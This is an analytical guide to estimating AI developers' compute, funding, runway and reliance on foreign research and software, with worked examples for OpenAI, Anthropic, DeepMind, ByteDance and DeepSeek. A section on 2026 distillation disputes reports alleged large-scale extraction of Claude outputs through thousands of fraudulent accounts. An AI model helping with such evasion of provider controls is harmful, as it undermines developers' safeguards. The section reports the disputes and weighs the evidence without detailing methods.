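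The gap between plans and working chips is even wider for ByteDance. The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports* puts the cost of the Malaysian project at more than $2.5 billion if it goes ahead. Aolani was then operating about $100 million worth of hardware. That is about 4% of the planned spending and would be around 3,600 H100e. ByteDance was also in talks about capacity in Indonesia, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*.

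ByteDance's largest foreign cluster is probably the one with Oracle. *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2025) credits this partnership with making Johor the world's second-largest AI hub. ChinaTalk names the cluster as the biggest variable in its estimate of rented compute. Even counting every planned chip, the deals with published chip counts total only about 135,000 H100e, or 13% of ChinaTalk's median. Most of the rest of the estimate depends on clusters like this one, whose size analysts have to guess.

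### Why a national total can't be shared out

Dividing the 2.8 million H100e among Chinese companies is not a reliable way to estimate how much each one has. ChinaTalk's demand count assumes five major Chinese laboratories and ten medium-sized ones. An equal split among those 15 would give each about 187,000 H100e, roughly nine times the 20,000 or so chips that Liang Wenfeng reportedly told investors DeepSeek had. The shares could be weighted by revenue or model quality instead, but no published data show that compute tracks either.

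Much of the total also belongs to organisations that don't build leading models, such as surveillance agencies, universities and carmakers. Cloud companies like Alibaba rent chips to other developers, so the same chips could again be counted twice. Smuggled chips are the hardest to assign to an organisation, because Epoch AI's evidence on resale comes from vendors and seldom identifies the final user. Epoch AI estimates how much compute individual developers use, but according to its *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), these estimates initially cover only American companies.

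It is safer to build a company's total from its own deliveries, data centres and contracts, marking each as working, planned or only suspected. The national total can then be used to check that the companies' figures do not add up to too much. ByteDance's total varies widely depending on what is counted. TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026) reports that it legally received about 10,000 H200s, or 10,000 H100e. Adding Aolani's working hardware makes about 14,000, and including everything planned with Aolani raises the total to about 101,000. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with another 123,000 H100e of Huawei chips, "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance, which would bring the total to 224,000. That is sixteen times the 14,000 figure, and neither includes the Oracle cluster in Johor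 or any of ByteDance's other chips in China.

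## Working out how much money a company can spend

The clusters ByteDance plans in Malaysia will add to its compute only if it can pay for them. To judge what a developer could build next, an assessor therefore has to estimate how much it can spend. Funding news is a poor guide because one headline figure often combines several kinds of capital.

### Forms of capital

| Form | What the figure measures | What the company can spend |
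|---|---|---|
| Valuation | Price of the newest shares × number of shares | Nothing |
| Money raised | What investors have agreed to pay | Only what they have paid so far |
| Cash received | Money in the bank | All of it, after unpaid bills |
| Conditional commitment | What investors will pay if the company meets a target | Nothing until it meets the target |
| Cloud credits | Computing, usually at list price | Computing from one provider |
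| Supplier's investment | Money from a company that also sells to the developer | What is left after the purchases agreed in return |
| Debt | Borrowed money | All of it now, but with interest and repayment later |
| Parent's support | What the parent company allocates | As much as the parent allows |

In late 2026, OpenAI was trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The new investors would own about 1.6% of the company, and the price they paid would set the value of the other 98.4%. By November, it had completed only an initial $11 billion of the round, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The $11 billion is the only one of these three sums that OpenAI could spend.

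Cloud credits are often worth less than their face value. If a provider charges $3 per chip-hour against $100 million of credits while ordinary customers pay $2, the credits replace only about $67 million of spending.

A supplier's investment can return to the supplier as purchases. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer that agrees to buy $10 billion worth of the chipmaker's chips, the developer gets the chips but has no extra money for salaries or electricity. An assessor who adds the $10 billion to the developer's capital and the chips to its compute counts the same deal twice.

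Much of what an AI company spends can go back to one of its investors. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports figures from OpenAI's audited accounts showing that services from Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders, cost OpenAI $17.2 billion in 2025, half of its total costs. This isn't suspicious by itself, since OpenAI would have had to buy computing from someone, but it means that money Microsoft invested could return to it as payment for services.

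Investors can also be customers. Microsoft and SoftBank, both shareholders, paid OpenAI a combined $1.17 billion in 2025. If all of that counted as revenue, it was 9% of OpenAI's total for the year. A developer in this position could lose funding and sales at the same time.

### Runway and cash burn

A company's runway is how long it can keep going without new funding:

runway = available cash ÷ cash burned per period

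Cash burn is the money that leaves a company minus the money that comes in, not counting new investment or loans. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had just over $50 billion in assets, including roughly $24 billion in cash. *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 cash burn at $8.5 billion. At that rate, its runway would be 2.8 years.

That would have been far too optimistic. The Information reported in *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) that OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in 2026, and at that rate $24 billion lasts just over six months. A runway calculation should use the burn expected in the coming period, though even the company may misjudge that. OpenAI's $45 billion was about 80% more than it had forecast, so its forecast must have been around $25 billion.

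An operating loss, the amount by which a company's running costs exceed its revenue, is a poor substitute for cash burn. OpenAI's accounts for 2025 show how far apart the measures can be:

| OpenAI in 2025 | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 13.1 |
| Operating loss | 20.9 |
| Net loss attributable to the company | 38.5 |
| Cash burn | 8.5 |

Some costs in the operating loss use no cash that year. Companies pay staff partly in shares, spread the cost of equipment over several years, and record bills before paying them. At the end of 2025, for example, OpenAI still owed Microsoft $3.64 billion. Customers who pay for a year's subscription in advance also bring in cash before the company counts it as revenue. But buying equipment or paying a supplier in advance uses cash at once and adds to the operating loss only later.

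The net loss is even less useful for working out how much a company can spend, because it can include losses that involve no cash payment. OpenAI, which became a for-profit company in 2025, recorded one such loss of $41.55 billion from changes in the value of investors' convertible interests and warrants.

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had $10 billion of revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026) explains that the adjusted figure leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares. Including that pay brings the operating loss to $13.5 billion, the same figure that the *Financial Times* reported.

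The adjusted loss grew by $0.8 billion from the second quarter to the third, although it fell from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue. The dollar amount matters more than the ratio for estimating runway.

OpenAI's adjusted losses for those two quarters add up to $21 billion, or $42 billion a year at the same pace. That is close to the $45 billion in cash it expects to burn in 2026. In 2025, however, its cash burn was only 41% of its operating loss, so an assessor can't use one year's ratio to convert another year's loss into cash burn.

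OpenAI began 2026 with about $24 billion and has completed $11 billion of its current round, but it expects to burn $45 billion this year. It therefore needs at least $10 billion from other investors or lenders to reach the end of the year, and may have received much more. Its current runway depends on how much it has received, so the balance from the end of 2025 is too old to use.

An assessor can still work out how long new money would last. OpenAI expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026). At that rate, the full $20 billion round would last six months, and the $11 billion already completed would last a little over three.

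### Spending commitments

Cash burn covers money a company has spent or soon will, but large developers have also promised to spend much more in later years. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) reports that a presentation from July gave a figure of $856 billion for compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts the company's computing commitments through 2030 at $750 billion.

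These figures may not measure the same thing. The first is a target, the second is a plan, and the third may include contracts that OpenAI could renegotiate or cancel. Stan also warns that part of the increase from $600 billion to $856 billion could come from adding infrastructure to the definition. To estimate what OpenAI must pay, an assessor needs the minimum payments in its contracts and the cost of ending them early.

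The July plan works out at $171 billion a year, nearly five times OpenAI's expected revenue for 2026. Yet the same presentation forecast a total cash burn of only $278 billion over the five years, because OpenAI expects its revenue to grow from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027 and $350 billion in 2030. If revenue grew at a constant rate from 2027 to 2030, it would total about $880 billion over the five years. If that total were 20% lower and OpenAI didn't cut its spending, the company would burn about $450 billion.

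Partners also carry some of the cost by building data centres and buying chips, and OpenAI pays them over time. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI had no debt in mid-2026 and spent only $46 million a quarter on buildings and equipment. The arrangement with partners helps explain both figures. A company with no debt can still owe a great deal in future rent. OpenAI also plans to borrow, but its lack of a credit rating from the major agencies makes loans expensive.

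Anthropic shows more clearly why future commitments matter. It raised more than $100 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, and its operating loss in the third quarter was only $567 million. At that rate of loss, the money raised would last 44 years. But Anthropic had signed computing agreements worth $517 billion in the previous 11 months, most of which it had yet to pay.

### Gross and net revenue

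In September 2026, several news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $70 billion. In October the reported figure fell to $50 billion, although OpenAI had not lost any sales. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) traces the difference to sales through partners such as cloud companies.

Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a developer's model, and the cloud company keeps $30. Under gross accounting, the developer records $100 of revenue and a $30 expense. Under net accounting, it records $70 of revenue and no such expense. The developer has $70 left either way.

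Anthropic uses the gross method, while OpenAI records only its share of certain partner sales. Mills reports that both methods comply with US accounting rules, and that the choice depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies.

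The extra $20 billion therefore adds nothing to what OpenAI can spend. Some of it may never have reached OpenAI, because the $70 billion may have included Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI has received no share of those sales since April 2026.

The restated figure is still useful for comparing how much customers spend on each company's models. Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, 70% more than OpenAI's $10 billion. The restatement raised OpenAI's annualised revenue from $50 billion to $70 billion. Raising its quarterly revenue by the same 40% gives $14 billion, which reduces Anthropic's lead to 21%. This assumes that partner sales were as large a share of OpenAI's business throughout the quarter as they were at the end.

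Profit figures also need to be compared on the same basis. On an adjusted basis, OpenAI lost $10.9 billion, while Anthropic made a profit of about $2.5 billion, an operating margin of 15%. Unadjusted, OpenAI lost $13.5 billion and Anthropic lost $567 million. Comparing OpenAI's adjusted loss with Anthropic's unadjusted loss would understate the gap between them.

Annualising revenue also causes confusion. OpenAI's $50 billion is its annualised rate of sales at the end of September. Multiplying its third-quarter revenue by four gives $40 billion, and OpenAI expects about $35 billion in revenue for the whole of 2026. All three figures use OpenAI's own accounting and differ only because sales grew during the year.

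They also provide a check on recent growth. OpenAI's revenue was about $5.7 billion in the first quarter, $6.7 billion in the second and $10 billion in the third. To reach its forecast of $35 billion for the year, it needs about $12.6 billion in the fourth, which is almost exactly a quarter of $50 billion. The forecast therefore implies very little growth since September. Radar Digital also described the company's revenue as stagnant in December.

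### A laboratory inside a larger company

Google DeepMind has no runway of its own, because Alphabet pays its bills and can raise or cut its budget at any time. The nearest thing to a published budget is the $16.76 billion that Alphabet reported for "Alphabet-level activities" in 2025.

Besides shared AI research, this line covers philanthropy, human resources and legal costs. It totaled $9.2 billion in 2023 and $10.5 billion in 2024, then rose by 60% in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 it was $5.4 billion, equivalent to about $22 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that AI research accounted for $15–20 billion a year of this spending by the end of 2025.

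Most of the increase probably went to AI research. But a large legal charge could explain part of one year's rise, so an assessor should check the notes to the accounts before treating that year's whole rise as growth at DeepMind.

The line may also leave out research closely tied to particular products, and it does not cover the cost of running Gemini for users. It is best read as a rough measure of DeepMind's research spending, with errors in both directions. By that measure, DeepMind's research budget was similar to OpenAI's, which was $19.2 billion in 2025.

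The same budget buys more compute at some companies than at others. Google uses its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin, so Epoch AI estimates that its compute costs under $1 per H100e-hour. At $1, half of the $16.76 billion would pay for about 960,000 H100e all year, and a third would pay for about 640,000. The accounts don't show which share is right, so they are only weak evidence of DeepMind's compute.

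Alphabet's finances matter more than this line for forecasting DeepMind's spending. Alphabet could double DeepMind's budget without asking outside investors for money, but it could also move the money to search or cloud services. An assessor should watch for changes in Alphabet's priorities, as they would watch for the next funding round at an independent developer.

### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

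Until 2026, all of DeepSeek's money came from its parent, Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund High-Flyer. In June 2026, DeepSeek completed its first outside funding round, raising just over 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion, according to *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026). A second round followed in October, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that it raised nearly $16 billion.

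| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | About 50 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan |
| Valuation | $52–59 billion | About $92 billion |
| Largest investors | Liang (20 billion yuan), Tencent (about 10 billion), battery maker CATL (about 5 billion) | Tencent and CATL-backed funds (about 10 billion yuan each), China Mobile and a Citic Securities entity (about 8 billion each) |
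| Others | NetEase, JD.com, Monolith, Loyal Valley Capital, Shixiang | China Telecom, Monolith, IDG Capital, Boyu Capital, Xiaohongshu, and affiliates of Meituan and NetEase, among others |

*DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) gives the sums for June and describes Tencent and CATL as still weighing their contributions. Liang provided 40% of the money, so outsiders put in only about 30 billion yuan. Dealmakers deliberately kept the first round small. One source quoted in *China's DeepSeek eyes US$70b valuation in new talks weeks after first round* (Jiang, 2026) said DeepSeek had limited it to a few selected backers, which left other investors looking for a way in.

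The list for October comes from company registration records, which Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* describes. The records show who invested and in what proportions, and that the investors together hold 17.3% of DeepSeek, but not how much they paid. The 105.5 billion yuan figure comes from press reports. At the reported valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, a 17.3% stake is worth about 106 billion, so the two sources are consistent. They aren't fully independent, because whoever calculated the valuation may have used the reported sum.

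Neither round seems to threaten Liang's control. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, links Liang's control to his decision to lead the June round himself. The October investors hold their shares through a single partnership, so their influence depends partly on who manages it. Together with the outside investors from June, they hold only about 24% of DeepSeek. Chinese company law requires a two-thirds majority for major decisions such as mergers, so they would need more than a third of the votes to block one. However, investors can negotiate vetoes by contract, and an assessor would have to see the shareholder agreement to rule them out.

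### Turning DeepSeek's money into compute

Computing power was the main purpose of the October round, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). At a rent of $1.50 per H100e-hour, one H100e costs $13,140 a year:

$16 billion ÷ $13,140 = about 1.2 million H100e for one year

That is about as much compute as Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025. It is also far more than DeepSeek can get, because the calculation assumes that someone will sell it that much computing at the market price. US export controls bar Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, and since November 2026 they have also restricted renting such chips abroad. For a company in this position, the formula needs a second limit:

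compute obtained = the smaller of (budget ÷ price) and (the amount suppliers can legally provide)

Chinese chips can't fill the gap quickly. ChinaTalk counted about 904,000 H100e of Chinese-made chips in China in spring 2026. That is less than the 1.2 million H100e needed, and other companies already use much of it. DeepSeek's reported plan for 160,000 Huawei chips would add roughly 80,000 H100e. Renting 80,000 H100e at $1.50 an hour each would cost about $1.05 billion a year, less than 7% of the October round.

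DeepSeek will probably pay more per unit than assumed, since it builds its own data centres and has few suppliers to choose from. It also has to pay its staff. But even at three times the assumed price, the 80,000 H100e would take only a fifth of the money. Chip supply, rather than money, is therefore likely to limit DeepSeek's growth in the near term. More money can still help DeepSeek, for example, to order chips years ahead, pay for a supplier's new production or hire engineers who get more out of its existing chips.

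### State support

Governments support AI developers by investing in them, making computing cheaper and buying their products. Each has a different effect on what a company can spend.

State investors took part in DeepSeek's October funding round. They included China Mobile and China Telecom, which are state-owned, and an entity of Citic Securities, whose largest shareholder belongs to a state-owned group. China Mobile and the Citic entity together provided about 15% of the money, which gives them an indirect stake of about 2.7% in DeepSeek. That stake is too small to give them control, and the Citic entity may have invested partly on behalf of clients. France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, has backed the developer Mistral AI, and Abu Dhabi's state-backed fund MGX has invested in OpenAI.

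A state investor's cash buys the same things as anyone else's. State investment can also be a sign that the government would rescue the company if it ran short of money, but an assessor shouldn't count a possible rescue as available cash. China's state telecoms companies also run large cloud businesses, so they could supply DeepSeek with computing as well as money.

Subsidised computing lets a company's own money go further. The Indian government's IndiaAI Mission covers up to 40% of the cost of computing for eligible developers. At the full rate, a developer with $10 million can use as much computing as an unsubsidised rival with $16.7 million. The European Union gives start-ups free time on public supercomputers, and some Chinese cities issue vouchers that pay part of a company's computing bill. The value of this support is:

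value of subsidy = chip-hours used × (market price − price paid)

The formula counts hours used because a government may announce a large budget and then struggle to install the chips or find suitable applicants. An assessor should also record the subsidy as either capital or compute, not both, to avoid counting it twice.

Government purchases are easy to overstate. In July 2025, the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The department could order much less, and even the full $200 million would cover less than two days of OpenAI's cash burn in 2026.

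A guaranteed purchase is worth more because the government has to pay for a minimum amount, and banks may lend against it. It could keep a small developer in business. But the product still has to be delivered, so a $100 million order that costs $70 million to fulfil adds only $30 million to what the developer can spend on other things.

### Warning signs in funding announcements

Phrases such as "up to", "as much as" and "in talks" mean that the money may not arrive. In October, Global Times reported that DeepSeek planned to raise as much as 100 billion yuan, and it eventually raised slightly more. OpenAI, by contrast, cut the target for its round to $20 billion and then gave investors more time. A lowered target or an extended deadline suggests that investors are hesitating over the price or the company's prospects.

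Reports of one funding round can also be mistaken for reports of several. DeepSeek's second round was reported to be in early talks in July. Reports in October gave a higher target and a total of nearly $16 billion, and the round appeared in registration records in November. An assessor who treated each report as new money could count the same round three or four times. Exchange rates cause smaller errors. Reports of the June round gave about $7 billion, "over $7 billion" and $7.4 billion for roughly the same amount of yuan.

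A funding announcement may not say who receives the money. When employees or early investors sell their shares, the buyers pay them, not the company. A round may also include loans that an investor has converted into shares, which reduces the company's debt but brings in no new cash.

If the largest investor also sells chips or cloud services, the assessor should look for a purchase agreement signed around the same time. The assessor should also discount the announced figure if payments are spread over several years or tied to new data centres. The best confirmation is later accounts showing that the cash arrived, which may take a year or more to appear for a private company.

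## Measuring dependence on foreign research, models and software

Some of a developer's most valuable resources never appear in its accounts because other people give them away. It can read a rival's papers, download open-weight models and build on free software without paying anyone. When these come from abroad, an assessor can measure dependence with a withdrawal test: what would the company lose if access stopped, and how soon? One way to express the loss is as a delay:

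delay = time to build the next model without access − time to build it with access

If a company would need 9 months with access and 11 months without it, losing access causes a 2-month delay. Both times are usually rough guesses. The assessor has to judge each channel separately, because after losing access a company keeps more from some channels than from others.

| Channel | What the company keeps | What it loses | When the loss starts |
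|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | Methods it has already learned | New methods | Gradually, over months or years |
| Open-weight models | Models it has downloaded | Later versions | At the next release |
| Open-source software | Its current copy | Updates and outside help | Over months |
| CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips | Its installed copy | Updates and support for new chips | When it needs a newer version |
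| Foreign offices and co-authors | What they have already shared | People who can't or won't move | Within weeks |
| Distillation from a closed model | Answers it has collected | New answers | The same day |

A cutoff can stop only what a company still receives from abroad. The company keeps what it has already learned, so a long history of foreign influence may cause no delay.

### Tracing cited research

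The reference list of a technical report is the best public record of whose research a team used. The assessor looks up the institutions listed on each cited paper, then checks how the team used it, because these lists include many works that the model doesn't depend on.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, from September 2026, has 99 references. Of these, 41 are for benchmarks and 6 are for programs that let a model work as an agent. Without the benchmarks, the model would be harder to compare with others but no worse. The remaining 52 references cover 51 works, because one paper is listed twice. DeepSeek's researchers mention 21 of these works only as background, comparison or supporting evidence. They used the other 30 to build the model, or developed them further.

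| Where most of the authors worked | Works used | Share | Share with core methods counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10 | 33% | 45% |
| Other Chinese organisations | 4 | 13% | 9% |
| Microsoft Research with Tsinghua University | 2 | 7% | 9% |
| Foreign organisations | 14 | 47% | 36% |

Ten of the 14 foreign works came from American companies, including four from Google. The other four include a paper from the University of Freiburg and one that the Soviet mathematician Yurii Nesterov published in 1983. An assessor who wants to know where DeepSeek finds ideas outside the company should leave out its own ten works, which makes the foreign share 14 of 20, or 70%.

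In the last column, each of the seven works behind the main parts of the design counts for three points. Five of these are DeepSeek's own, one is Nvidia's format for 4-bit numbers, and one is YOCO, a Microsoft and Tsinghua method that lets half of a model's layers reuse memory produced by the other half. With these weights, the foreign share falls from 47% to 36%. The weights are a judgement, so the assessor should publish both columns.

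Counting citations also misses methods that everyone takes for granted. V4.1-Flash is a Transformer, the type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, but its reference list doesn't include their paper. DeepSeek's own methods also build on foreign work, and *DeepSeek-V4* credits outside researchers for earlier versions of several parts of its design. An assessor who traced every idea back far enough would find foreign work behind almost any model in any country, so the withdrawal test need only go back to the works a team used directly.

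### Authors who cross borders

The rule for assigning a country to the two papers by Microsoft Research and Tsinghua determines whether the foreign or the Chinese share is larger. Microsoft is American, but its researchers on these papers worked mainly in Beijing. Classifying the papers by headquarters raises the foreign share to 16 of 30, or 53%, while classifying them by place of work raises the Chinese share to 53% instead.

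Assigning papers to countries by the employer's headquarters is better for the withdrawal test, because Microsoft decides what its researchers may publish. Assigning them by place of work is better for judging whether a country has people who could continue the research. If a paper has authors in several countries, the assessor can give each author an equal share of it. A Moonshot AI paper that DeepSeek cites has 28 authors, one of whom was at the University of California, Los Angeles, so it counts as 96% Chinese.

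An author's country of training belongs in a separate column and shouldn't change the country assigned to the paper. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate in the United States, but no one can withdraw that education. If a researcher trained in China works at Google in California, Google controls the research, although the researcher would take some of the knowledge with them if they moved.

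Researchers can also bring an outside method into the company when they join it. Yuxian Gu was first author of one of the two Microsoft and Tsinghua papers, and V4.1-Flash lists an author with the same name. If a CV confirms that they are the same person, DeepSeek now employs someone who helped invent the method.

To measure current reliance on foreign co-authors, the assessor should count them by employer and role over the last two or three years. DeepSeek doesn't list individual authors' affiliations, so the absence of foreign institutions from its papers is weak evidence that it has no foreign co-authors. Company websites and job adverts can reveal research offices abroad. The assessor should then find out how many people work in them and what only those people can do, since closing an office of 50 people would do the company little harm if they could all move.

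### Tracing a model's ancestry

A model can inherit its design, its trained weights or both. MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a report by a German think tank, describes the Baichuan and Yi models as using the design of Meta's Llama. A company that copies a published design still has to do its own training. If it starts from someone else's weights, it avoids most of that work:

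inherited share = base model's training compute ÷ (base model's training compute + compute added)

DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A company that continued training it on another 500 billion would inherit about 97% of the final model's training compute. If DeepSeek stopped releasing models, the company could keep using the weights, but to get a stronger base model it would need another supplier or enough chips, data and skill to train one itself.

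The assessor can start with the model's documentation and licence, then compare its configuration file and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) with those of earlier models. If both models' weights are public, comparing them gives stronger evidence of whether one was adapted from the other. An adapted model's weights usually stay close to the original's, while models trained separately have very different weights even if they share a design.

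DeepSeek reports training both the language model and the image-reading part of V4.1-Flash from scratch, so it seems not to have built on foreign weights. It used SmolVLM, a small model from the American company Hugging Face, to judge the quality of training data. Some of its data came from Common Crawl, an American archive of the web, and GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing code. If DeepSeek lost access to either, it could keep using the copies it already has but couldn't get new data from that source.

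### Listing the software

For each piece of software a company uses, the assessor should record who owns it, what the licence allows, and how much work replacing it would take. The assessor can start with the infrastructure sections of the company's technical reports and the packages that its public code imports.

PyTorch, a widely used open-source toolkit for building AI models, began at Meta. MERICS considers it unlikely that the US government could cut off China's access, because the licence is permissive. Chinese developers seem to prefer foreign toolkits. On Gitee, a Chinese site for sharing code, a search for Huawei's alternative, MindSpore, returned 684 results, while PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow each returned more than 10,000. That preference is weak evidence of dependence, since developers could keep using and modifying their copies of PyTorch.

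CUDA creates a stronger dependence because Nvidia owns it and most AI models use it. Moving a model to another company's chips can mean rewriting and retesting a lot of code. In 2025, MERICS reported that Huawei's equivalent, CANN, was much less mature. Huawei's chips still crashed at random, and changes to CANN could require major rewriting of a model for the next chip.

DeepSeek has replaced some of this software. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company's engineers wrote their own library for matrix multiplication to replace Nvidia's standard one. They also replaced most of the model's PyTorch operations with code written in TileLang, an open-source programming language. They tested a method for speeding up mixture-of-experts models on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, and it ran general inference 1.5 to 1.73 times faster than strong alternatives. But the version they published is written for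 CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so replacing Nvidia's library did not remove the dependence on Nvidia.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training all the parameters of DeepSeek's V4 models on Huawei's chips. This suggests a company could post-train without CUDA, but it is weak evidence about pre-training, which took nearly all of V3's chip time. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next major model on Huawei chips, which would be a much better test.

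An assessor can convert the work of switching software into a delay. If moving a company's code would take 200 engineer-months and 50 engineers could share the work evenly, the move would take four months. The company would probably have to switch chips at the same time, so the assessor should count that delay only once across software and hardware.

### The distillation disputes of 2026

Distillation (training one model on another's outputs) can create a dependence that no reference list would show. American developers routinely distil their own models into smaller ones, but there is a dispute about Chinese companies distilling American models without permission.

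Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) makes the most detailed accusation, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, payment patterns and request metadata. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

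In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). In September, three US security agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens since 2024 (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models (SecureWorld, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

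China's commerce ministry called the agencies' claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). That doesn't address the claim about fraudulent accounts. Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. After US officials said that Moonshot had distilled American models to make Kimi K3, several researchers objected that there was no evidence and pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

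Anthropic's account is specific enough that large-scale extraction seems likely. But Anthropic is a rival that supports export controls, and outsiders can't check its claim without the underlying logs. The agencies' advisory is further evidence, though it is not fully independent if the agencies relied on logs from the same American companies.

### How much distillation could explain

Showing that a company collected Claude's answers doesn't show how much they improved its model. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector. An assessor can at least compare the amount of text with what training requires. If each exchange produced 5,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the totals would be:

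| Company | Alleged exchanges | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.75 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 17 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 65 billion |
| Alibaba | 28 million | 140 billion |

Even Alibaba's total is tiny next to the 33 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro. But developers mostly use distilled text after pre-training, to teach a model to reason, write code or use tools, which takes far less data. The final fine-tuning set for DeepSeek's R1 held about 4.3 billion tokens. MiniMax's alleged total is about 15 times that size, and DeepSeek's is about 17% of it.

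Traffic volume can also understate how much a developer benefits. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers, and a model can learn a lot about which answers are good from a short grade. The counts cover only the traffic that Anthropic detected on its own models.

Distillation can't explain everything about these models, however, because Claude's answers don't show how to build a mixture of experts or reduce the memory a model needs, two of DeepSeek's main achievements. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that training on text from leading models is a very efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but far from the main driver of Chinese progress. The best test would be to post-train two copies of the same base model, one on the distilled text and one on the company's own, and compare their scores. Nobody outside the companies has the data to do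 this.

ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted that progress would be slower (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). If ByteDance kept to the ban, its models give a rough idea of what a Chinese company can do without distillation. But ByteDance has far more money and data than Moonshot or MiniMax, so those two companies might fall further behind without distillation than ByteDance did.

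Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, thinks the dependence is serious. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports his argument that distilled models' abilities may not last as American companies get better at blocking extraction. Blocking extraction doesn't remove abilities a model already has, so his argument can only apply to later models. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback for some companies, with independent laboratories hurt more than large technology companies.

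The setback also depends on what else a company could use. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that open-weight models have become strong enough to serve as teachers. A company that lost access to Claude could learn from another Chinese company's model instead. It would lose only the added benefit of learning from Claude rather than that model, not the whole benefit of distillation.

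An assessor can look in an individual model's answers for signs that it was trained on another model's output. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, by Lee, Zhou and colleagues, does this partly by testing what a model reveals about its own identity. A model that identifies itself as Claude may have learned from Claude's answers. But such answers are also common on the web, so a developer can collect them unintentionally.

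### Foreign use of Chinese models

Many developers outside China also depend on Chinese open-weight models, which they build on. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, pre-trained its Inkling model independently but began fine-tuning it on text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Sequoia notes that this was legal, while OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit equivalent use of their models' outputs.

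Alibaba's Qwen is the most widely used model family in research. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that 22% of papers using a single model family used Qwen, compared with 1.9% for Google's open-weight Gemma and 0.7% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Qwen accounted for 49.9% of the open-weight choices in these papers, and Chinese models together accounted for 60.5%. Among 2026 papers that compared several families, 62.1% included Qwen.

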